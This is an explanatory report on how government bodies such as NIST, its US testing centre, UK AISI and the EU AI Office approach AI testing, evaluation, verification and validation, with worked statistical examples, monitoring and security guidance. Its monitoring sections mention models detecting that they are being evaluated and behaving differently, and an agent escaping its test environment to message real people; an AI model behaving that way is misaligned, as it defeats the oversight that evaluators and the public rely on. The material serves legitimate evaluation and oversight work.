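# The scope of government standards bodies' work on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation

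## What are these bodies, and what do testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean?

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are the activities that establish how far an AI system meets its stated objectives. Medicine, manufacturing and nuclear energy have their own versions of this work. In AI, government bodies write guidance on how to test systems, help draft technical standards, and in some cases test companies' models themselves. Most of what they publish is voluntary, though a law or a contract can make it binding.

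### Four kinds of body

The bodies have similar names and overlapping tasks. What separates them most clearly is what each can make a company do.

A national measurement institute works out how to measure things and publishes the methods. The American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST also evaluates systems itself. It began with automated fingerprint identification systems in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's web pages now use in place of "AI".) In July 2026 it announced another programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). NIST is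 not a regulator, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model or change one.

Government testing institutes concentrate on the most capable models. The US centre, which is part of NIST, was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The centre has run joint tests with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its listed tasks don't include compelling developers to cooperate. It needs a developer's consent to see a model before release, but it can assess an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, without asking, as it did with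 GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The cybersecurity tests that the White House settled in August 2026 for the most advanced American models are also voluntary, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). In November 2026, ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

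Formal standards organisations write documents and leave the testing to others. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a subcommittee, SC 42, for AI standards that apply across industries. CEN and CENELEC are the European equivalents of ISO and IEC. NIST's March 2026 presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* notes that government agencies are just one group of participants among many in the American system. NIST can bring a well-prepared draft to a committee, but it can't dictate the result.

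The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator, so it can compel companies to comply. It oversees providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission lists these powers in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says that informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first tool. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).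 It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

An evaluation by the AI Office and one by UK AISI might use the same prompts and scoring, but only the AI Office has the legal power to require access to a model if the developer refuses.

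### Guidelines, standards and regulations

These bodies also produce different kinds of document, and people often call all of them "standards".

| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Often a single agency, such as NIST | Nobody |
| Voluntary consensus standard | Interested parties in a standards organisation | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it |
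| Mandatory standard | Usually a standards organisation; a public authority then makes the text binding | Everyone whom that law covers |
| Regulation | A public authority with legal power | Everyone whom it covers |

A standard differs from a guideline in the procedure used to produce it. ISO uses the word "standard" only for a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies, sets out what the procedure requires. The process must be open to interested parties, and no single interest may dominate it. Participants must have due process, including time to review drafts and access to one another's objections, and a way to appeal. Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), probably its best-known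 AI document, is therefore a guideline, even though some standards cite it.

Sources differ on whether the table's term "mandatory standard" makes sense. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory, which makes the term a contradiction. It calls a document with which compliance is mandatory a technical regulation, and the glossary on StandardsPortal, a website about standards and trade, redirects readers from "mandatory standard" to "technical regulation". The general ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for both mandatory and voluntary standards. This broader usage has merit because agencies often incorporate voluntary standards in regulations, either in full or by citing their titles, as StandardsPortal explains. Incorporation changes a standard's legal force without changing its text.

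American agencies have a strong reason to work this way, because Circular A-119 requires them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own in regulation and procurement, unless the voluntary standards would be unlawful or impractical to use. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why in a report to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

### The four terms

NIST defined the four TEVV terms in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a document it intends to hand to a standards committee. NIST labelled these provisional definitions its "current understanding" and asked for comments, but they are a reasonable place to start because they draw heavily on older ISO definitions.

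NIST treats evaluation as the umbrella term, although the abbreviation TEVV suggests four steps of equal rank. In NIST's usage, verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods for carrying out an evaluation.

*Evaluation* means determining, in numbers or in words, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. For example, a company can evaluate software vendors by comparing them against its needs. The evaluator must define and document both the criteria and the method, so a manager who tries a chatbot for ten minutes and likes it has not evaluated it in this sense.

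*Verification* means checking whether the developers built what the specification called for. *Validation* means checking whether the product meets the requirements of its intended use. A developer can verify a system using the specification, but validating it requires knowing who will use it, where, and for what.

*Testing*, the most tightly defined of these terms, means determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. This is narrower than the general ISO/IEC definition, which *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives as determining characteristics "according to a specified way to carry out an activity". Read strictly, the narrower definition would exclude much of what AI developers call testing. Experts who improvise attacks on a chatbot to find flaws may be doing valuable evaluation, but nobody could repeat their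 procedure exactly. NIST singles out "red teaming", the usual name for such attacks, as a term that people in AI use inconsistently and often at odds with its meaning in other fields.

### A worked example: the triage model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The specification in the contract requires the model to take in age, complaint and vital signs, assign one of five urgency levels within two seconds, and put at least 95% of critically ill patients in the top two levels.

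The vendor verifies the model against those requirements. Some of this is measurement, such as timing responses when many requests arrive at once, and some is closer to going through a checklist, such as checking whether the model accepts the listed inputs.

The hospital then validates the model for its own patients. They may be older than the patients in the vendor's data, many may speak through an interpreter, and the nurses may record complaints in a local shorthand. A model can meet the specification and still underrate these patients, because whoever wrote it did not have them in mind. The vendor is badly placed to notice this, which NIST describes as a general problem of AI supply chains: developers understand the model but are unlikely to know how customers will use it, and end users have the opposite problem.

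To test the model, the hospital assembles a fixed dataset of, say, 5,000 past cases with known outcomes, runs the model on them and counts the errors. Another team using the same dataset and procedure should get nearly the same score. Testing helps to verify the model if it uses reference cases named in the contract, and to validate it if it uses the hospital's own records.

The score still needs interpreting. If 200 of the 5,000 patients were critically ill and the model caught 190 of them, the measured rate is the 95 percent that the contract requires. But with a sample of 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 91 to 97 percent, so the test doesn't show whether the vendor delivered what it promised. NIST warns that many findings about AI systems will be probabilistic in this way, and that they go out of date because patients change and vendors update their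 models.

Finally, the hospital interviews its nurses about when they overrule the model and whether they have stopped looking closely at patients it marks as low priority. This is evaluation without testing, because the interviews yield no accuracy score and a second interviewer might hear different things. It still has to meet the general definition, so the hospital should fix its criteria and document its method. Interviews introduce more subjectivity than a dataset does, but they can also reveal a failure that no set of past cases contains, because the failure lies in how people behave once the model is in use.

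### Conformity assessment

Besides its own findings, the hospital may want somebody to vouch formally for the model. This is the purpose of conformity assessment, which is a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a NIST presentation, reduces it to four questions about the thing being assessed, namely how it should perform, how we know that it does, who says so, and whether it will still do so next week.

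A requirement, often a standard, answers the first question. Assessors answer the second by testing, by auditing records, or by inspection, which allows for professional judgement. To answer the third, someone has to review the evidence, decide that it is sufficient and issue a statement to that effect, called an attestation. A test report alone does not do this. Surveillance, meaning repeat checks that keep the statement valid, answers the fourth.

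A statement that a product meets requirements is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the triage vendor signs it, and a certification if an independent body does. An accreditation body may also have checked that the certifier is competent. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Where more is at stake, governments often require independent assessment. US rules for children's products, for example, require third-party testing.

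A certificate is only as informative as the standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot certified under a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard from SC 42, sets requirements for an organisation's management system. A vendor with a 42001 certificate has shown an auditor how it runs its AI work, but the hospital can't learn from the certificate how many critically ill patients the model misses. Better standards will take time to develop. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST ranked TEVV methods and metrics among the topics ready for standardisation, but placed conformity assessment for AI among those that need more scientific work first.

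### Where TEVV stops

The boundary of TEVV determines what a measurement body does itself and what it leaves to others. A test can show that the triage model misses five critically ill patients in a hundred, but not whether that rate is acceptable. The hospital judges that when it decides whether to buy the model, a regulator does so when it sets a threshold for the market, and a court may have to if a patient's family sues. NIST accepts that TEVV methods may never fully address some heavily debated issues, including some about ethical behaviour.

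The boundary is hard to maintain in practice, though, because every evaluation starts from objectives that somebody has to choose. NIST plans to devote a clause of its proposed standard to governance, with guidance on how to set requirements, fund the work and keep assessors independent. Its online AI Resource Center likewise presents TEVV tools as a way to put the AI RMF into practice, so that measurement supports decisions about risk.

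Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, commented to NIST that AI evaluation "is not limited to TEVV" and also includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The disagreement is partly about wording, since NIST's definition of evaluation looks broad enough to cover most of what the company listed. But the wording affects who does the work. If studies of real-world impact count as TEVV, a measurement institute can make a case for running them and ask for the budget; otherwise they are left to firms and regulators, or nobody does them.

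Some of these bodies' tasks fall outside TEVV on any definition. For example, NIST's list of tasks for the US centre includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

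## What do the US testing documents tell an evaluator to do?

NIST gives its current advice on testing AI in five documents, all of them voluntary. Two are final and three are drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks on language models | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Final, February 2026 |
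| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment | Final, March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives (the "TEVV-Athlon") | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how far AI raises a person's ability to do a task | Initial public draft, November 2026 |

### Planning and running a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark evaluation, software gives the tasks to a language model and grades its answers, often with another language model as the grader. AI 800-2 covers only this kind of evaluation. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft. In the notice, NIST acknowledges that benchmarks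 cannot meet every objective, but suggests that they may be particularly useful to evaluators who are short of time, expertise or resources.

The draft divides an evaluation into three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, built on the draft with *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators. The guide covers the first two stages and explains some steps in more detail than the draft does.

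The evaluator starts by writing down the evaluation's purpose and exactly what it should measure. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a chatbot can answer customers' questions about their medicines. "Medical knowledge" would be too vague a target. The evaluator has to decide, for example, whether the target includes noticing that a customer is describing an emergency, and has to list what the evaluation leaves out. If the target has several parts, the International Network recommends measuring them separately or at least not mixing them up in the score.

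The evaluator next chooses a benchmark. A multiple-choice pharmacology exam is easy to grade, but customers don't write in technical language or offer four possible answers. The evaluator therefore needs either some evidence that exam scores are related to good answers for customers or a different benchmark. Reading the test items by hand helps, as does checking for saturation, where the leading models all score so highly that the benchmark no longer separates them. A model trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones. A score of 10 percent could be strong or poor, depending on how well people do on the same questions.

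The evaluator then sets the protocol, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring of the answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a practice-by-practice review, lists NIST's design principles for this step as comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict. For example, the same prompt may suit one model and not another, so giving it to every model may not be a fair comparison. The International Network says evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do at its best.

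Evaluators use the term capability elicitation for the work of finding that best performance. They may have to rewrite a prompt because the model misunderstood the task or refused to attempt it. They will underestimate the model if they put in too little effort, but too much tuning to the particular test questions produces a score that the model won't match on other questions. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

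After that the evaluator writes the code, runs the evaluation and looks for bugs. The evaluator should also test any automated grader by comparing its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The answer key may also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) on simulated customer service. An agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task looked overconfident if the key marked it wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost every agent's confidence was a better guide to its success.

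### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two things that a benchmark score, such as 70 percent correct, can be used to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. The two estimates may be about the same, but their uncertainty differs.

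Suppose a model answers 100 questions 10 times each. Its true success rate is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, so its mean accuracy is 0.70. The standard error is roughly how far the measured score would typically be from the true score if the evaluator repeated the test.

For benchmark accuracy, repeating the exercise means asking the same 100 questions again, so only the model's answers vary:

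- The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the harder ones, or 0.17 on average.
- There are 1,000 answers, so the variance of the mean score is 0.17 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00017.
- The standard error is √0.00017 ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

For generalised accuracy, the evaluator would also draw 100 new questions, and might happen to draw easier or harder ones:

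- Every question's success rate is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the variance between questions is 0.2² = 0.04.
- There are only 100 questions, which adds 0.04 ÷ 100 = 0.0004 to the variance of the mean score.
- The total is 0.0004 + 0.00017 = 0.00057, and the standard error is √0.00057 ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4 percentage points.

Now suppose a rival model scores 73 percent, with similar standard errors, and its developer announces a 3-point lead. The uncertainty in both scores affects the difference. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, which comes to 1.8 points for these 100 questions and 3.4 points for the wider population of questions. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the rival's lead is −0.6 to 6.6 points on these questions and −3.6 to 9.6 points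 on the wider population. Both intervals include zero, so the evaluator can't rule out that the two models are equally good.

To support the narrower claim, the developer would need only about 15 attempts at each question instead of 10 to make a 3-point lead on this benchmark statistically significant. The broader claim needs more questions, because extra attempts don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be sampled. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error for generalised accuracy would stay at 2 points per model. With this method of comparing two separate scores, the developer would need about 490 questions, each answered 10 times.

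A question-by-question comparison can reduce that number, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. In the best case, the rival is exactly 3 points better on every question and the differences between questions cancel out. With the original 1,000 answers per model, the standard error of the lead is then about 1.8 points for both claims, so the lead is still not statistically significant.

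NIST asks evaluators to state whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy and to choose a method that fits, rather than prescribing one formula for all evaluations. A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy, but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

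### What the mixed models add

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). Statisticians in other fields use it routinely, but few AI evaluators do. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, often a bell curve, rather than treating them as 100 unrelated numbers. Every tested model's answers then help to estimate how hard each question is.

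NIST tried this method on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from simpler methods but had narrower confidence intervals. The method also showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different things may be difficult for models and humans, or the labels may be inaccurate even for humans.

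A further use is to separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results differed more between questions but were relatively consistent across attempts at the same question. On the logic task, the models were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Someone using a model for the table problems could therefore learn which ones to check by hand, but this would work less well for the logic problems.

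The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the worked example above, the questions form two groups, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, so a GLMM that assumed a single bell curve of difficulties would be wrong. A plot of the estimated difficulties might reveal the mistake, and NIST counts being able to check assumptions this way as one of the method's advantages.

### Reporting results, and the problem of reliability

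In the last stage of AI 800-2, NIST asks evaluators to quantify their uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The developer in the example could say that its model scored 3 points higher on these 100 questions and that the difference may be due to chance. The draft also suggests looking at results for individual questions as well as the average, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

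Princeton University researchers support these steps, but consider the draft too focused on accuracy. They ran 14 leading models more than 500 times and measured four aspects of reliability: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with changes such as a reworded instruction, recognises when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it does. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. Rewording was a particular weakness. Agents that coped well with technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, could still fail when a request was reworded.

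They also used a language model to audit full transcripts of the customer service tasks and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. Transcripts matter because the final accuracy score treats such an error like any other failure, although a customer would probably mind it more than an answer in the wrong format.

The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks and models that are now about a year old or more. But their basic objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A company can't tell from an average success rate of 70 percent whether an agent always fails at the same three tasks in ten, which the company could assign to people, or fails unpredictably. Separating the sources of variance, as AI 800-3 does, would help with this, but it wouldn't show how the agent reacts to rewording or how bad its failures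 are.

The remaining disagreement is largely about cost. The draft lets evaluators choose how many times to attempt each question, balancing cost against uncertainty, whereas the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their protocol uses five runs per task, plus further runs under altered conditions. The extra runs seem worth the cost when an agent can spend money or delete files without asking anyone. For a rough comparison of two chatbots, a single run over more questions may be a better use of the same budget.

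### Testing people who use the model

A benchmark tests the model alone, but governments often want to know what a person can do with it. For example, they may want to know whether a novice could use a chatbot to carry out a cyberattack that would otherwise be too difficult. SP 2400-801 covers this subject. NIST released it on 24 November 2026 with the notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and comments are open until 22 February 2027.

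"Uplift" is the improvement in a person's ability that comes from using AI. The International Network left uplift studies out of its own guide, but describes them as comparisons with a "status quo", such as having only an internet search. The standard method is to randomly assign some volunteers to work with the model and others to work without it, give both groups the same task, and compare how many succeed.

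These studies are expensive for the precision they offer, because each data point requires a separate volunteer. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with a search engine, and 18 of another 40 succeed with the AI. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40), or about 11 points. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −6 to 36 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no uplift to more than double the success rate. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many volunteers.

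The results also depend on the choice of volunteers and tasks. Findings from biology students may not apply to novices or experts, and researchers have to replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that are difficult in the same ways. The comparison group is becoming harder to define, since ordinary search engines now include AI. Despite these problems, an uplift study can measure whether a model helps people do a task, which a benchmark can't. A model may be able to list every step of a procedure and still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

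### The TEVV-Athlon

AI 200-2 is for organisations that still need to decide which kinds of evidence to collect. NIST presented it in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a method for building a customised assessment of any type of AI, from older statistical models to agents. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026. NIST also asked again for comments on its definitions of the four TEVV terms.

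The framework contains no list of tests that every system must pass, as the risk consultant Larry Marks emphasises. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives its four stages as follows:

1. *Articulate and organize.* The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and how.
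3. *Apply and measure.* It carries out the assessment.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It works out what the evidence means for the decision it has to make.

The design work produces the TEVV-Athlon, a set of "Events" and "Tools" that provide data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital buying a triage model, one Event might be a run through 5,000 past cases, and another might be a week in which the model rates real patients while nurses make the actual decisions. The Tools could include a scoring script and a questionnaire for the nurses. Both Events might provide data on a Block about missed emergencies, and the questionnaire might provide data on a Block about whether nurses trust the model too much.

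Collecting several kinds of evidence also gives some protection against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people target it. According to Marks, NIST warns in the draft that a system optimised for a benchmark may not do equally well in the real world, and recommends complementary methods, including real-world tests. A vendor that tunes its triage model to the 5,000 past cases can improve its score without helping any future patient, but it would have a harder time tuning the model to the nurses' experience of using it.

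Marks sees the framework's flexibility as its main value but expects organisations to be tempted to turn it into a checklist, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. To resist this, Marks suggests asking what any evaluation was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what they didn't test.

These are good questions, but they don't solve two problems with flexibility. If two hospitals design their own assessments of the same model, the results are hard to compare, and comparability is one of the principles of AI 800-2. An organisation that sets its own objectives can also choose ones that its system is sure to meet. A sensible compromise would be to include one or two common benchmarks among the Events and tailor the rest.

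### Monitoring after deployment

All the evaluations so far can take place before a system goes into general use. AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), covers monitoring afterwards and gives several reasons why testing beforehand isn't enough. Most of that testing happens in controlled environments that leave out much of how people use a system. Models can also respond differently to the same input, and some have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in normal use.

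The authors sort monitoring into six categories. The last column of this table applies them to the triage model.

| Category | Question | What the hospital might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of critically ill patients it puts in the top two levels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often nurses overrule it, and why |
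| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to manipulate the inputs |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Handling of patient records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients now wait longer |

AI 800-4 surveys problems and gives no instructions for carrying out any of this. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal experts, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people. Participants repeatedly asked for guidelines that don't yet exist. They disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, how often, and who should act when something goes wrong.

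The hospital would face some of the difficulties. To know whether the model has become less accurate, the staff need to know which patients were in fact critically ill. They may find out days later, or never if the patient goes elsewhere. They also need a baseline from before deployment and a threshold for action. For example, if the model used to identify 95 percent of critically ill patients and identified 92 percent last month, the staff have to decide whether to switch it off, investigate or wait another month. The records that would help them decide may be split between the hospital, the vendor and a cloud provider, and privacy law may limit what they can share.

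Other problems are harder to solve with better organisation. A model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring could mislead the people who rely on the results. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to see what users do with the models, and can't withdraw them after release.

The survey is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how serious each problem is. Two of the workshops were by invitation, and the number of comments on a topic partly reflects who attended. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that research has neglected the subject. The literature search ended in June 2025, so the survey misses more than a year of newer work.

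NIST has since started to address one of the gaps, the lack of guidance on handling incidents. It held another workshop in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

### What testing can't establish

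NIST's 2025 outline of its proposed TEVV standard sets out some limits that would remain even if NIST finished all these documents and every evaluator followed them.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every permitted input. Engineers can do this for some small, critical programs, but according to NIST it is "not generally achievable" for large models. Engineers usually manage a complicated system by checking its parts separately and then checking how they fit together, but large AI models are hard to divide into parts. Their training data are also often unavailable or too extensive to review. An evaluator can still verify a model in the looser sense of checking it against a specification, but has to rely on samples of its behaviour.

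Testing a sample of questions gives an estimate of how likely a model is to fail, but it is least informative about rare failures. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent tests, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. At a rate just under that limit, the model would still give almost 3,000 dangerous answers to a million similar questions. Ten thousand tests without a dangerous answer would lower that number to about 300. These estimates hold only if the test questions resemble the ones people will actually ask, and the number of possible situations grows far faster than anyone's testing budget.

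Results go out of date, so NIST suggests that evaluators may need to repeat their work regularly or evaluate continuously. It also suggests that their reports should explain how far the findings will still apply as conditions change. When a report gives a score, readers also need to know the model version and the date of the test.

Evaluators can't turn every objective into a test. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction. An evaluator can break it down into things software can count, such as how often users repeat a question, or can ask users in a survey how satisfied they are overall. Counting is more repeatable, but a survey may get closer to what people mean by satisfaction. For some objectives, neither approach is rigorous enough for a setting that demands high assurance.

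A precise test can also hide a bad choice of objective. NIST describes an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but tests only the model. The test may be careful and its result correct, but it does not cover the infrastructure the model runs on, which an attacker might well target first.

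## What do the bodies do besides testing and evaluation?

Government standards bodies also write advice on managing risk and securing AI systems, help products work together, support agencies that buy AI, and report on foreign competitors. NIST and the US centre do all of this. UK AISI also funds research and publishes testing software, which the US centre uses.

| Kind of work | Main American example | Relation to TEVV |
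|---|---|---|
| Risk management | AI RMF | Depends on it for evidence about risks |
| Security guidance | Guidelines for protecting AI systems and data centres | Mostly separate |
| Interoperability | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Separate, except for security |
| Procurement support | Agreement with the General Services Administration | Depends on it |
| Strategic assessment | Reports on Chinese models | Uses its results |

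### Risk management

NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It organised the framework under four functions:

- *Govern:* set policies, assign responsibilities and train staff. This supports the other three functions.
- *Map:* work out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- *Measure:* assess those risks, in numbers or in words, and track them over time.
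- *Manage:* decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and prepare for failures.

Most TEVV work falls under Measure. It relies on Map for its objectives, and the people responsible for Manage need its results.

Each function lists outcomes, and organisations choose how to achieve them. In July 2024, NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile describes 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of personal data and help with making weapons, and suggests about 200 actions for managing them.

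One of the outcomes, Manage 2.4, is that an organisation can override or switch off a system that isn't working as intended, and that specific people know this is their job. For generative AI, NIST suggests setting the criteria for switching a system off in advance and reviewing them regularly. It also suggests planning how to tell users about the shutdown and any alternatives.

The insurer whose chatbot answers customers' questions about their medicines could have reviewers read 500 conversations a week and switch the chatbot off if they find more than two serious errors. The manager on duty would have the authority to do this without asking anyone, and customers would get a phone number instead.

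The insurer needs statistics to choose a sensible rule. Suppose it can tolerate one serious error in 500 conversations, and that this is the chatbot's true rate. By chance alone, the reviewers would find three or more errors in about 8 percent of weeks, so the insurer would occasionally shut down a chatbot that had not become worse. Waiting for two bad weeks in a row would cut these false alarms to under 1 percent, but would leave a faulty chatbot running for longer.

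In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised version as future work in a presentation to its advisory committee. The change could also affect the generative AI profile, because its 12 risks include threats to the integrity of information, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

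### Security

NIST's security guidance for AI mostly adapts its older cybersecurity documents. The broadest example is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas:

- *Secure:* protect the AI systems that an organisation uses.
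- *Defend:* use AI to improve the organisation's own cyber defences.
- *Thwart:* prepare for attackers who use AI.

For the hospital with the triage model, this could mean preventing outsiders from tampering with the model's inputs, using AI to spot suspicious log-ins, and preparing nurses for convincing AI-written phishing emails. The document is a preliminary draft from December 2025. It goes through the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, and discusses priorities in all three areas for each outcome.

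The profile helps an organisation decide what to prioritise. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which give more detailed help with safeguards. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adapts them to a particular use. One control in the catalogue is to give each user only the access their job requires. An overlay for AI agents might explain how to limit the access of software that reads email and runs other programs. NIST published a draft outline in January 2026.

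A third project concerns the security of the buildings and computers where companies train and run models. An intruder who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere without the developer's monitoring. The Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In March 2026, NIST planned to compare existing standards with what AI facilities need, then draft a baseline standard with optional stricter requirements. It intended to weigh security against construction delays and inconvenience for operators.

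NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) presents a draft, SP 800-239, that compares AI data centres with high-performance computing systems, the large scientific computers for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft describes how the two differ in hardware, software, workflows and storage, identifies the resulting threats, and outlines possible solutions. Comments closed on 25 September 2026.

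In autumn 2026, the US centre also published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. AI 800-4 covers only systems already in use, but incidents can happen earlier. For example, an agent might escape its test environment and message real people. The developer then needs to know who can stop the run, which records to keep and whom to warn.

Most of this guidance is separate from TEVV because following it doesn't establish how well an AI system meets its objectives. Securing a data centre, for example, doesn't show whether the model it houses is useful. However, organisations need tests to find out whether their safeguards work, and the US centre has done much of its own security testing on agents.

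### Interoperability: the AI Agent Standards Initiative

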